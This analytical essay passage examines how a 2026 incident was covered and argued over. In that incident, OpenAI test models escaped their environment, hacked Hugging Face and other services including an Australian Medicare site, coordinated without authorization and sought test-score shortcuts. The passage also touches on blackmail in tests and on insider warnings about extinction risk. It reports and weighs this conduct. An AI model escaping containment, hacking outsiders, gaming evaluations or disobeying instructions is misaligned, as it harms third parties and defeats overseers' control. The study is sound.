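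*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* acknowledges that researchers may need hundreds of attempts to elicit a behaviour, but argues that their aim is to find out whether it exists and what brings it out. It suggests timing how long people take to elicit blackmail. This would give the public a rough measure of how likely the behaviour is, which the headlines lacked.

A real event can show that the dangerous situation and the bad behaviour occur together outside a laboratory. Lynch and colleagues mention an AI agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its code, to pressure him into accepting it. Nobody had set this up as a test, so the case weakens Sacks's point that such behaviour stays in the laboratory, although the agent was not trying to avoid replacement. A single case cannot provide a rate, though, and a test can provide one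 only for situations that the testers invented.

### Does the coverage change what people think?

Researchers know little about how stories like these affect public opinion of AI. In *Where Risk Travels*, Yao and Xi (2026) drew on the social amplification framework to survey 811 users of generative AI in mainland China about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. People who perceived more hallucination tended to perceive more media hype. Those who perceived more hype saw AI as riskier and were more inclined to share information about it, but no more inclined to check what the AI told them.

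The survey found only associations, so it can't show that the media caused this pattern. It also measured people's impressions of the coverage, not the coverage itself, and people who already worry about AI may notice more of its errors and remember more of the alarming stories. If the media did cause the pattern, alarming coverage would be making people more worried without making them more careful.

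A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, deals with part of this problem. If researchers also record what each person's news sources published between interviews, they can test whether people who saw more alarming coverage became more worried than they had been. This rules out the explanation that those people were more worried from the start, but other changes between interviews could still account for the result. For example, someone who starts using a chatbot at work may read more about AI and also grow more worried because of the errors they see it make.

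A randomized experiment can show cause and effect, as Zhang's does by varying who issues a warning. To study the blackmail story, researchers could randomly assign people to see the BBC's headline alone, the same headline with the words "in a fictional test" added, the full article, or an article about another subject. They would ask everyone about AI risk beforehand, immediately afterwards and a month later. If the original headline made people more worried than the amended one, the difference would be due to the missing words. However, a single reading in an experiment is very different from seeing repeated stories over months.

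Researchers can sometimes study the effects of real coverage if a survey is already under way when a story breaks. People interviewed just before and just after 22 May 2025, when Anthropic published the system card, should have been much alike, so a sudden difference in their answers would suggest that the news had affected them. But the blackmail story would not be the only possible cause, because Anthropic launched a more capable model on the same day and Google had presented new AI features at its developer conference two days earlier.

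## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: one event, several readings

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. They took information that could help them score higher on the test. The direct harm was limited, but the target was a real company, whereas the blackmail test involved a fictional engineer and harmed nobody.

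The public learned about the incident in stages. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI system had attacked it, and told the police, but it did not know whose system it was. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible, and a week later it added that the models had also got into four accounts at other online services. In late August, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers published long reports. Jackson and Ford (2026) explain in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 AI agents (copies of a model working through tasks on their own) had exchanged messages, about 700 had joined the attack, and OpenAI staff had seen the first signs in May.

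Many commentators settled on a reading in July, before any of those figures were public. The August reports contained new material for both people who feared the models and people who blamed the company, much as Plous's articles described both a fault and the safeguard that caught it.

### A feat of capability

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, sounded more impressed than angry. Klonick (2026) reports in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that he thanked OpenAI's team and found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously!" OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and said it implied that hacking abilities seen in tests also work in the real world. The main evidence for this is that the models worked for days without human help and got past defences at two companies, partly through previously unreported software flaws.

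It is hard to judge an AI's hacking skill without knowing how well its targets were secured. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, as saying that "the front door was left open" at some of the other services. He wasn't describing the break-in at Hugging Face itself, which seems to have taken more skill.

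The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that Hugging Face had something to gain too, because its business benefits from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That would make its praise for the attacker weaker evidence than a victim's praise normally is, since victims usually have little reason to flatter. The company stressed that the leading closed models had refused to help it respond to the attack, while a Chinese open-weight model had helped. Delangue then shared posts that praised the Chinese model for defending the company, although by Alexander's account it had only analysed records of the attack afterwards.

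If the capability reading were right, it would also create a problem for OpenAI. *A big week for AI denialism*, by the journalist Casey Newton in Platformer, points out that OpenAI's safety policy requires it to halt further development of a model with "critical" hacking abilities until it has specified strong enough safeguards. Some safety experts thought the incident showed that OpenAI's models had reached that level. Newton asked OpenAI whether they had, and got no answer.

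### A warning of lost control

Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prevent AI from causing human extinction, said the break-in demonstrated the threat from superintelligent AI and again called for an international ban on developing it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated the incident, warned that "another jump like this could put us in very dangerous territory". She has also written that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating by AI models known six months earlier to an AI takeover that begins inside the AI company itself.

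Cotra thinks AI agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. The date is useful, but the forecast will be hard to check if no agent uses this ability, or if one does and nobody notices.

The evidence for this reading is that nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face. Alexander notes that the test asked them to solve each problem by the intended method, so they disobeyed an instruction as well as getting past a barrier. They also cooperated on a large scale, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

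However, OpenAI never lost the ability to switch the models off. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) explains that the agents reached the internet but kept running on OpenAI's computers. Buck Shlegeris, whose organization Redwood Research took part in the investigation, suspects that some of the models had received no safety training at all. If so, the incident cannot show that such training fails. Alexander respects Shlegeris's suspicion but calls it only a guess. Shlegeris also fears that people worried about AI will overstate what the incident shows and look foolish when more evidence comes out.

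The economist Tyler Cowen drew some comfort from how little harm the models did. Alexander objects that nobody should feel safer about a hurricane because its outer edge brought only light rain. He is mostly right, but a mild first case is some evidence that serious ones are rare. Suppose 95% of AI break-ins would be mild in a world where serious ones are rare, and 60% in a world where serious ones are common. One mild break-in has a likelihood ratio of about 0.63, which by itself would lower a 50% estimate that serious ones are common to 39%. But if a break-in was also three times as likely to happen at all in the world where serious ones are common, the combined ratio is about 1.9, and the estimate should rise from 50% to 65%.

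Accounts also differ on why the harm stayed small. OpenAI says Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the activity, while Alexander says the models had already taken everything they were looking for. If Alexander is right, the harm was limited because the models were looking for little, and the outcome is no evidence that anyone's safeguards worked. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that OpenAI was lucky its models had hit another AI company and not ordinary people.

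### A failure of ordinary engineering

Security specialists were often more appalled by the test than impressed by the models. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said in an interview posted by the AI Now Institute, where she now works, that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. An analysis in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 11 September, cited in Higgins's *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), also blamed human decisions. A week later, Bolt's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026) took up the same reading on the conservative site Townhall, so this reading appeals to more than one political camp.

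Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which had removed the protections that normally stop its models from hacking so that it could measure their full ability. It had also left the test environment connected to a service for downloading software. Khlaaf, who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, told Booth (2026), for *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet.

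OpenAI also missed several warnings. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) compiles this sequence from the company's disclosures.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent posting messages and reaching the internet without permission | Let it continue |
| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to the test | Decided the test need not stop |
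| 5 July | A serious compromise of one of its internal systems | Made partial fixes and resumed the test on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | – |
| 19–20 July | Another alert, then confirmation that its models were responsible | Shut down the research models on 23 July, but found one still running on 29 July |

The decision to resume on 7 July resembles NASA's decisions to keep flying with damaged O-rings. In both cases people had seen a fault several times, it had not yet hurt anyone, and stopping would have been expensive.

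In OpenAI's defence, an employee told Booth that models had escaped from test environments before and that staff always tried to close the gaps, but that nobody could anticipate everything "a creative AI can do". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies for AI legislation, likewise thinks that even the best security practices may not be good enough in future. Khlaaf could reply that a test environment with no connection to the outside world would have contained the models. That solves the problem for tests, but companies also sell AI agents to do work that requires the internet, so they can't isolate those agents in the same way.

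Beth Barnes of METR, the other organization in the investigation, thinks OpenAI deserves some credit for removing the protections. It had to remove them to learn how dangerous its models might be if misused, and it could have avoided the risk by not testing. But when a company turns off one safeguard, it needs the others more.

### A marketing story

Some people on social media thought the incident was a publicity stunt, but the order of disclosure makes this very unlikely. Hugging Face announced the attack and called the police before it knew that OpenAI was involved, so a stunt would have required OpenAI to commit an apparent crime against another company and wait for the victim to report it. Even Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, grants that the event was real and fascinating.

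Kate Klonick, a law professor, argues that OpenAI described a real failure in the most flattering way available, though she does not think it planned the breach. Its announcement portrayed the models as so capable and persistent that they broke out, and the apology, in her words, "doubles as an advertisement". OpenAI also enrolled Hugging Face in a programme that gives security teams access to its models, and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

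Klonick calls this an example of what Lee Vinsel named criti-hype, and she worries mainly about its effect on policy. She argues that people who accept OpenAI's description will look for ways to restrain an overpowering machine. She thinks the evidence shows a company that cut corners, which calls for more ordinary remedies: mandatory incident reports, independent audits of testing, liability for harm to outsiders, and security standards for the tests.

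Newton calls the marketing theory "ridiculous" and groups it with other arguments as "AI denialism". He writes that OpenAI lost control of its models and took days to notice, and that any benefit from seeming powerful could hardly outweigh that. Klonick quotes Jake Williams, a security expert, who asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again. By November, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of at least four states had opened inquiries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused training after the incident. Alexander counts the pause as evidence against the marketing theory, provided Altman was telling the full truth about the reason for it.

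These costs are good evidence that the incident wasn't a stunt, but they aren't good evidence against Klonick's argument. A company in serious trouble may well still describe its situation as favorably as it can. Her argument also leaves open whether the alarming claims are true, since a claim can help sell shares and still be correct. OpenAI's tone is almost no evidence either way, because the company would have reason to call its models extraordinary whether or not they were. The findings of Hugging Face and the outside researchers are better evidence.

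Newton's label fits some of his targets better than others. He was replying to users of the social network Bluesky, one of whom argued that there was nothing to worry about because the model had merely learned from hacker stories and science fiction. Newton answered that if models act out what they read, that is more worrying. The label fits Klonick and Khlaaf less well, because they think the incident was serious and blame the company. Newton discloses at the top of the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

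### "Rogue" agents and "civilizations"

Much of the argument has been about word choice. According to Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, early headlines said the models had gone "rogue", and the Associated Press joked that the director of *The Terminator* had warned us. After the August reports, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*. He described a "conspiracy" among agents, some of which "sacrificed" themselves for the others, and compared one coordinating agent to Alexander the Great.

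In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson objects that neither report mentions civilizations. OpenAI attributed the incident to the models' extreme persistence, their habit of earning high scores by unintended means, and their unauthorized communication. One agent wrote that its "gut" favoured a sacrifice, but this doesn't show that it felt anything, since these models learned to write from human text. Olson thinks such language makes people forget that OpenAI had seen warning signs and failed to act. Patel replies that it makes no sense to avoid words like "motivation" and "collaboration" when the behaviour is hard to understand without them.

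The two are partly talking about different things. "Collaboration" describes what the agents did, and the records can show that they divided up work and shared results. "Brave comrades", another of Patel's phrases, implies that the agents have an inner life, for which the records are poor evidence. An account can say that the agents collaborated without implying this.

People use "rogue" in at least two senses. The Foundation for American Innovation uses it to mean that the agents acted without any human's knowledge or approval, which is accurate. Critics such as Eryk Salvaggio, in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, take it to mean that the machine acted independently of the people who built and deployed it. Salvaggio worries that those people then avoid responsibility for the result. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* that a model that pursues its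 assigned goal in a way its makers would have forbidden is exactly what researchers mean by a misaligned AI.

Calling an agent "rogue" does not logically excuse its maker. If a dog escapes through a gate that its owner left open, the owner is to blame however wild the dog is. The word could still affect whom people blame, but nobody has tested this for the Hugging Face incident, and experiments on self-driving cars conflict on whether people blame machines more than humans. Headlines used the word from the first week, but this did not prevent the official inquiries.

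Nguyen and colleagues have a narrower concern, that investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved may never examine what managers decided. That seems a real risk, because the model's behaviour is new and interesting, and an inquiry could spend months on it while learning little about why staff let the test continue in June.

### Which claims can be true together

To break into Hugging Face, the models had to try to get out and the barrier had to fail. The engineering critics have strong evidence that the barrier was weak, so the escape shows much less about the models' skill, but no less about their readiness to try.

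In a hypothetical example, a brilliant hacking model would escape from a well-built test environment half the time and a merely competent model 1% of the time, while a badly built environment would let them out 100% and 80% of the time. Someone who starts with a 30% estimate that the model is brilliant should raise it to about 96% if the model escapes from the well-built environment, but only to 35% if it escapes from the badly built one. Khlaaf's criticism is therefore a good reply to anyone who presents the escape as proof of brilliance, but a poor one to Cotra, who is also worried that the agents set out to defeat the test at all. Shlegeris has a better reply to her, which is that these models may not have had the training that is supposed to prevent this.

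Newton similarly concludes that the labs are responsible for their models and do not fully control them. Some claims do conflict, though. Higgins writes that the agents coordinated because their instructions told them to, which contradicts OpenAI's description of the communication as unauthorized. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no evidence that the agents "could not be controlled", but this is true only in the sense that OpenAI could have switched them off. OpenAI did not work out what the agents were doing until about a week after the break-in, which was too late to stop it.

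Miotti and Klonick agree more about what went wrong than about what to do. Miotti wants an international ban, whereas Klonick would let companies continue under closer supervision. But someone who accepts both accounts could support Klonick's measures now and still think them insufficient for more powerful models.

### The investigators and their limits

*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three days after OpenAI's announcement, former board member Helen Toner was among those pressing the company to release "far more details" so that others could learn from the incident. OpenAI chose to bring in three outsiders, Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, whom Jackson and Ford describe as among the most respected researchers in their field.

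OpenAI gave the three of them six days to study well over a thousand long transcripts, or more than 55 per person per day. They could not read everything, so they relied heavily on analysis by an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the incident. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". They had no access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents, and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Much of the fuller data reached them late, and Greenblatt said it greatly changed their understanding of what had happened. Their report did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

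Jackson and Ford found these limits more frightening than the findings, because the company that had let the models escape also chose the investigators and decided what they would see, and no law would stop it from doing the same next time. Higgins took the same limits as a reason to doubt the alarm, and advised readers to take the report's conclusions "with a grain of salt". Nguyen and colleagues concluded from the limits that the public record detailed the agents' behaviour but left out much about the company's conduct.

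A gap in an investigation makes its findings less certain, but the missing facts could have made the incident look better or worse. Someone who was already worried can assume there was worse behaviour that the researchers had no time to find, while a sceptic can assume an innocent explanation. Both are treating missing evidence as support for what they already believed. Nguyen and colleagues have a stronger argument, because the topics left out were not random. An inquiry that examines the agents but not the safeguards will learn more about the agents, whichever was more to blame.

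The investigators were industry-affiliated in that they depended on OpenAI for access, and their employers exist to study dangerous behaviour by AI, so people had reasons to suspect them of favouring the company or of overstating the danger. Besley and colleagues found that adding a university to a project with Kellogg's did not make people think it much fairer, and OpenAI may likewise not have gained much trust by inviting them in. In their favour, the investigators openly described the weaknesses of their own work. Cotra also made a public criticism that a company would not want to hear from people it had invited, saying that the world should not have to rely on companies to let investigators in.

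### What persuaded people in focus groups

In July and August, the research firm Engagious tested how conservative and liberal Americans responded to warnings about AI. Participants listened to a script and turned a dial to show how they felt about each part. The first version, tested on 28 and 29 July, argued that people should worry about catastrophic risk because the heads of AI companies did, and it named Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

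In the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face incident. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident before, and many were horrified. Dangers that had seemed like speculation or scaremongering in July now seemed plausible, and participants began to mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

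This is weak evidence that incidents persuade people whom experts cannot. Focus groups involve few people, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing, which participants received much better, and it acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. Admitting an audience's main objection can itself make a speaker more convincing. To isolate the effect of the incident, Engagious would have had to change nothing else and assign people to the two versions at random.

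The script also gave only one reading of the incident, in which a model escaped, hacked others and practised deception. Nobody in these groups heard Khlaaf's account, in which the same events show that a company neglected basic precautions. Hearing it might have left participants just as keen on regulation but less afraid of machines.

Participants may not have needed to fear a catastrophe to support the policies Engagious tested, because they already supported all six in the first round whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. An earlier study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

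Arguments alone changed people's estimates very little in another test, which its organizers called "small and scrappy". In 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked about 570 Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, showed each of them one argument, and asked again. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that in the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3%.

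Some of this movement was probably noise. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, and people rated it among the three most compelling. In the first, smaller poll, the researchers listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimate while 7 raised it.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, which fits the conservatives' response to Musk, Altman and Amodei. But a reader of the post suggested a simpler explanation. The argument included an expert estimate of about a 5% chance of extinction, while the participants' own estimates had an average of 24% and a median of 11%. Many participants may have lowered their estimates because the experts seemed less worried than they were.

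AI Impacts measured probabilities and Engagious measured reactions to a speech, so the two results are not directly comparable. There is still good reason to give a real event more weight than an argument. A clever person could write a plausible case for AI risk whether or not AI was dangerous, so such a case is weak evidence. AI agents are less likely to break into a company if they are safe, so a break-in is stronger evidence.

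### A bill that would not have applied

One policy the focus groups supported was a "kill switch" to turn AI off in a crisis. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to require one and cited the incident in support. A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face reported the attack, so the incident was not the bill's original inspiration, but it gave the idea a much larger audience.

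Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Operators would have to keep the ability to shut these systems down, and would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and operators that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. In late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January.

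The bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face incident. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* also concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power.

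This supports Klonick's argument that lawmakers had chosen a remedy for the wrong problem. OpenAI could already stop the models, and its staff decided in June and July to let the test go on. The reporting rule comes closer to what was missing, but even if it had covered tests, a company could have waited until 20 July, a week after the break-in, to report the alert of 5 July.

Existing state laws did not require OpenAI to report the incident either. Booth explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, but that the final version did not, after lobbying by OpenAI and others.

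### Late news from Australia

In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The direct harm seems to have been slight. The site held aggregate figures on health spending, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Albanese said the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026), but it did open some files that were not public, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

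Albanese was angrier about the delay, saying that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). Hollingworth reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) that he described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained directly to Altman about the late disclosure, and that the breach may also have affected three other government systems. Coker places the breach in June, but AsiaOne reports that Albanese dated it to 18 July. OpenAI may not be responsible for all of the delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal "delays and worries in Canberra".

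The anger fits Eiser and White's results on concealed mistakes, but late disclosure does not necessarily mean concealment, since OpenAI may have found the breach only while searching its records after July.

The delay also makes earlier reassurances less informative. On 28 July, OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face break-in, apart from a few cases in which models had used exposed credentials. It said it was notifying the owners of the affected services. The statement may have been accurate, because the Medicare breach was smaller, but it gave Australians no indication that an agent had been inside a government website. Because incidents can be reported two or three months late, a month without reports is weak evidence that AI agents behaved well during that month.

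## Warnings from inside the AI companies in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, and the post had more than 100 million views within days. No AI system had done anything new, but the resignation started a larger public argument about extinction than any of the summer's break-ins had. Kasperson and colleagues had listed such resignations "in conscience" among high-signal events as early as 1988.

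### An old warning and a new audience

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He had believed general AI was decades away, but no longer did. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Hinton put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. At the end of May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

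Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), resigned in May 2024. He complained that the company put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

Coxon's complaint was similar. He had spent three years on pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He thought this because researchers who can see the hazards carry on for fear that a competitor will move faster. He also argued that private companies should not make this decision alone.

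Afterwards, people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, wrote that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade, which was more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Two other safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account.

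Hubinger added that he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about a future superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* includes this caveat in the article but not in the headline, so many readers will have missed it. The two estimates are consistent because they concern different systems, but someone who read only the headline could easily have thought the forecast was about the chatbot they already used.

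Less than a month later David Robinson, a senior employee, left OpenAI. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. A week later Robinson told National Public Radio that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

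On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, published an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, in which he urged safety-minded staff to follow these examples.

### Witnesses and forecasters

Coxon, Hubinger and Robinson made three kinds of claim, and working at an AI company qualifies a person to make some of these claims more than others.

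Coxon's most quoted claim was about what his colleagues believe, which an insider is very well placed to report, and Hubinger's reply confirmed it. The claim was not new to anyone who had read the 2023 statement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, recalls that the typical machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. Yet Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic among millions of people who had just discovered that researchers routinely discuss such odds. So the post could justify a large change of mind in a newcomer but almost none in someone who had followed the debate.

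Robinson's claim was about the behavior of a company he had watched for three and a half years, and he gave a reason that outsiders can judge for themselves. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures" that grow in scale as the systems become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face break-in, which happened after OpenAI staff had seen several warning signs and let the test continue.

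Trial and error worked well for the shuttle's main engines, but engineers had investigated those faults on test rigs, where a failure could not kill a crew. Robinson's argument is strong if AI companies have no similarly safe place to test, and the July incident suggests that OpenAI had none, since its test environment was connected to the outside world. OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its safety practices does little to answer him, because a company would say that whether or not its culture was broken.

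Hubinger's position helps him much less with his 10% figure, which is a forecast. He knows more than outsiders about unreleased models and how poorly alignment methods work, but he has no special insight into how governments will respond or whether self-improving AI will arrive when he expects. No forecaster has a track record on such questions. Axios notes that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas ordinary people hear it as if Boeing's head of safety were warning of a one-in-ten chance of disaster with its next generation of aircraft. Boeing could support its figure with test-flight data, but Hubinger has nothing comparable. The lack of data makes his number less precise, but it is no reason to think the true risk is lower.

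Coxon's view of Anthropic was also partly a forecast. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls him a whistleblower, but he told the reporters that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He expected that it eventually would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". Whistleblowers usually reveal hidden misconduct that investigators can look for, but Coxon revealed none.

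### Does the warning cost the speaker anything?

Courts and historians give extra weight to statements that harm the person who makes them. Coxon had a claim to this kind of credibility because he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" its valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he has a financial interest in the industry, but by leaving when he did, he gave up a chance to profit from Anthropic's reputation for powerful technology.

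Critics questioned the motives of employees who gave warnings but stayed at their companies. Hubinger's post came weeks before Anthropic's expected public share sale, which could value the company at $2 trillion. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that many people took the post as either a blunder or "fear marketing". The charge of fear marketing resembles criti-hype, except that here the critics were the industry's own staff. The article also mentions a suspicion that big companies want regulations that only they can afford to meet.

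How much such motives matter depends on the speaker's position.

| Position | Example | What the person can see | Reasons to sound the alarm | Reasons to keep quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving executive | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | The models, the plans and the finances | Makes the product seem powerful; may bring rules that suit the company | May frighten customers and investors |
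| Serving researcher | Hubinger, Marks | Unreleased models and safety research | Shares the company's interests; draws support to their own field | May anger the employer |
| Leaver | Coxon, Robinson | The company up to the day of leaving | Attention; a wish to justify the decision | Lost pay, lost access |
| Outsider with company access | Ajeya Cotra of METR | Whatever the company agrees to show | Works for an organization that exists to study the danger | May not be invited back |

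Stanciuc calls Hubinger "a serving executive", which blurs the useful distinction between executives and researchers. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and he can slow his company down. If he doesn't, people may reasonably ask whether he believes his estimate. He could answer that a less careful company would then take the lead. A researcher who gives a similar estimate can at most persuade a superior or resign.

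Evidence about motive is often ambiguous too. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reports that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a campaign fund that supports AI safety. An admirer will conclude that he gave the money because he is worried about AI, while a critic will conclude that he wants rules that would hold back his rivals. The donation is equally likely under either explanation, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

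Suspicion can be put into the likelihood ratio. Let *h* be the chance that a speaker would sound the alarm whatever the evidence showed. Then the warning's ratio is:

$$\frac{h+(1-h)\,P(\text{honest warning}\mid\text{danger})}{h+(1-h)\,P(\text{honest warning}\mid\text{safe})}$$

For illustration, an honest insider might warn the public 60% of the time if AI is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe. With no suspicion of hype (*h* = 0), a warning is 3 times as likely if AI is dangerous, and a reader who starts with a 30% estimate of danger should raise it to 56%. If *h* is 10%, the ratio falls to about 2.3 and the estimate should rise to 49%. If *h* is 50%, the ratio is 1.33 and the estimate should rise only to 36%. On these assumptions, even a warning that is probably advertising gives the reader no reason to go below 30%. Some people feel safer when they suspect hype, but suspicion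 is only a reason to ignore the warning.

Marketing is only one source of *h*. Someone who was convinced before joining a company that AI would be disastrous would also warn of it, whatever they saw there. Anthropic has always presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, so it probably attracts such people. Giving up shares shows that Coxon was sincere, but sincere people can overestimate or underestimate a danger. NASA's managers may have sincerely believed that the O-rings were safe.

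Anthropic's share prospectus could be a test of the company's sincerity. American regulators require companies to disclose their risks to investors before going public, and Nolan notes that these could include existential ones. A paragraph on extinction would show little about what the directors believe, because lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of in case investors sue over one that they left out. Leaving extinction out would be more informative, because the omission would be hard to explain after the alignment lead had put the chance above 10%.

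### A change of mind is better evidence than an old belief

One way around the problem is to look for insiders who have changed their minds. Someone who used to be relaxed about the risk but became alarmed while working with the latest models is probably reacting to something they saw. Someone who has always put the risk at 10% adds no new evidence by repeating it.

Hinton's departure in 2023 and a later statement by Paul Christiano were both informative for this reason. Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, rejoined the company in September 2026 as a member of its board and safety committee. According to Semafor, he had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people could make it safe. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano was taking up a post at OpenAI to reduce that risk, so he had some reason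 to stress it, but he would have had the same reason in earlier years. Hubinger also made a smaller revision when he said that self-improvement was happening "faster than we thought".

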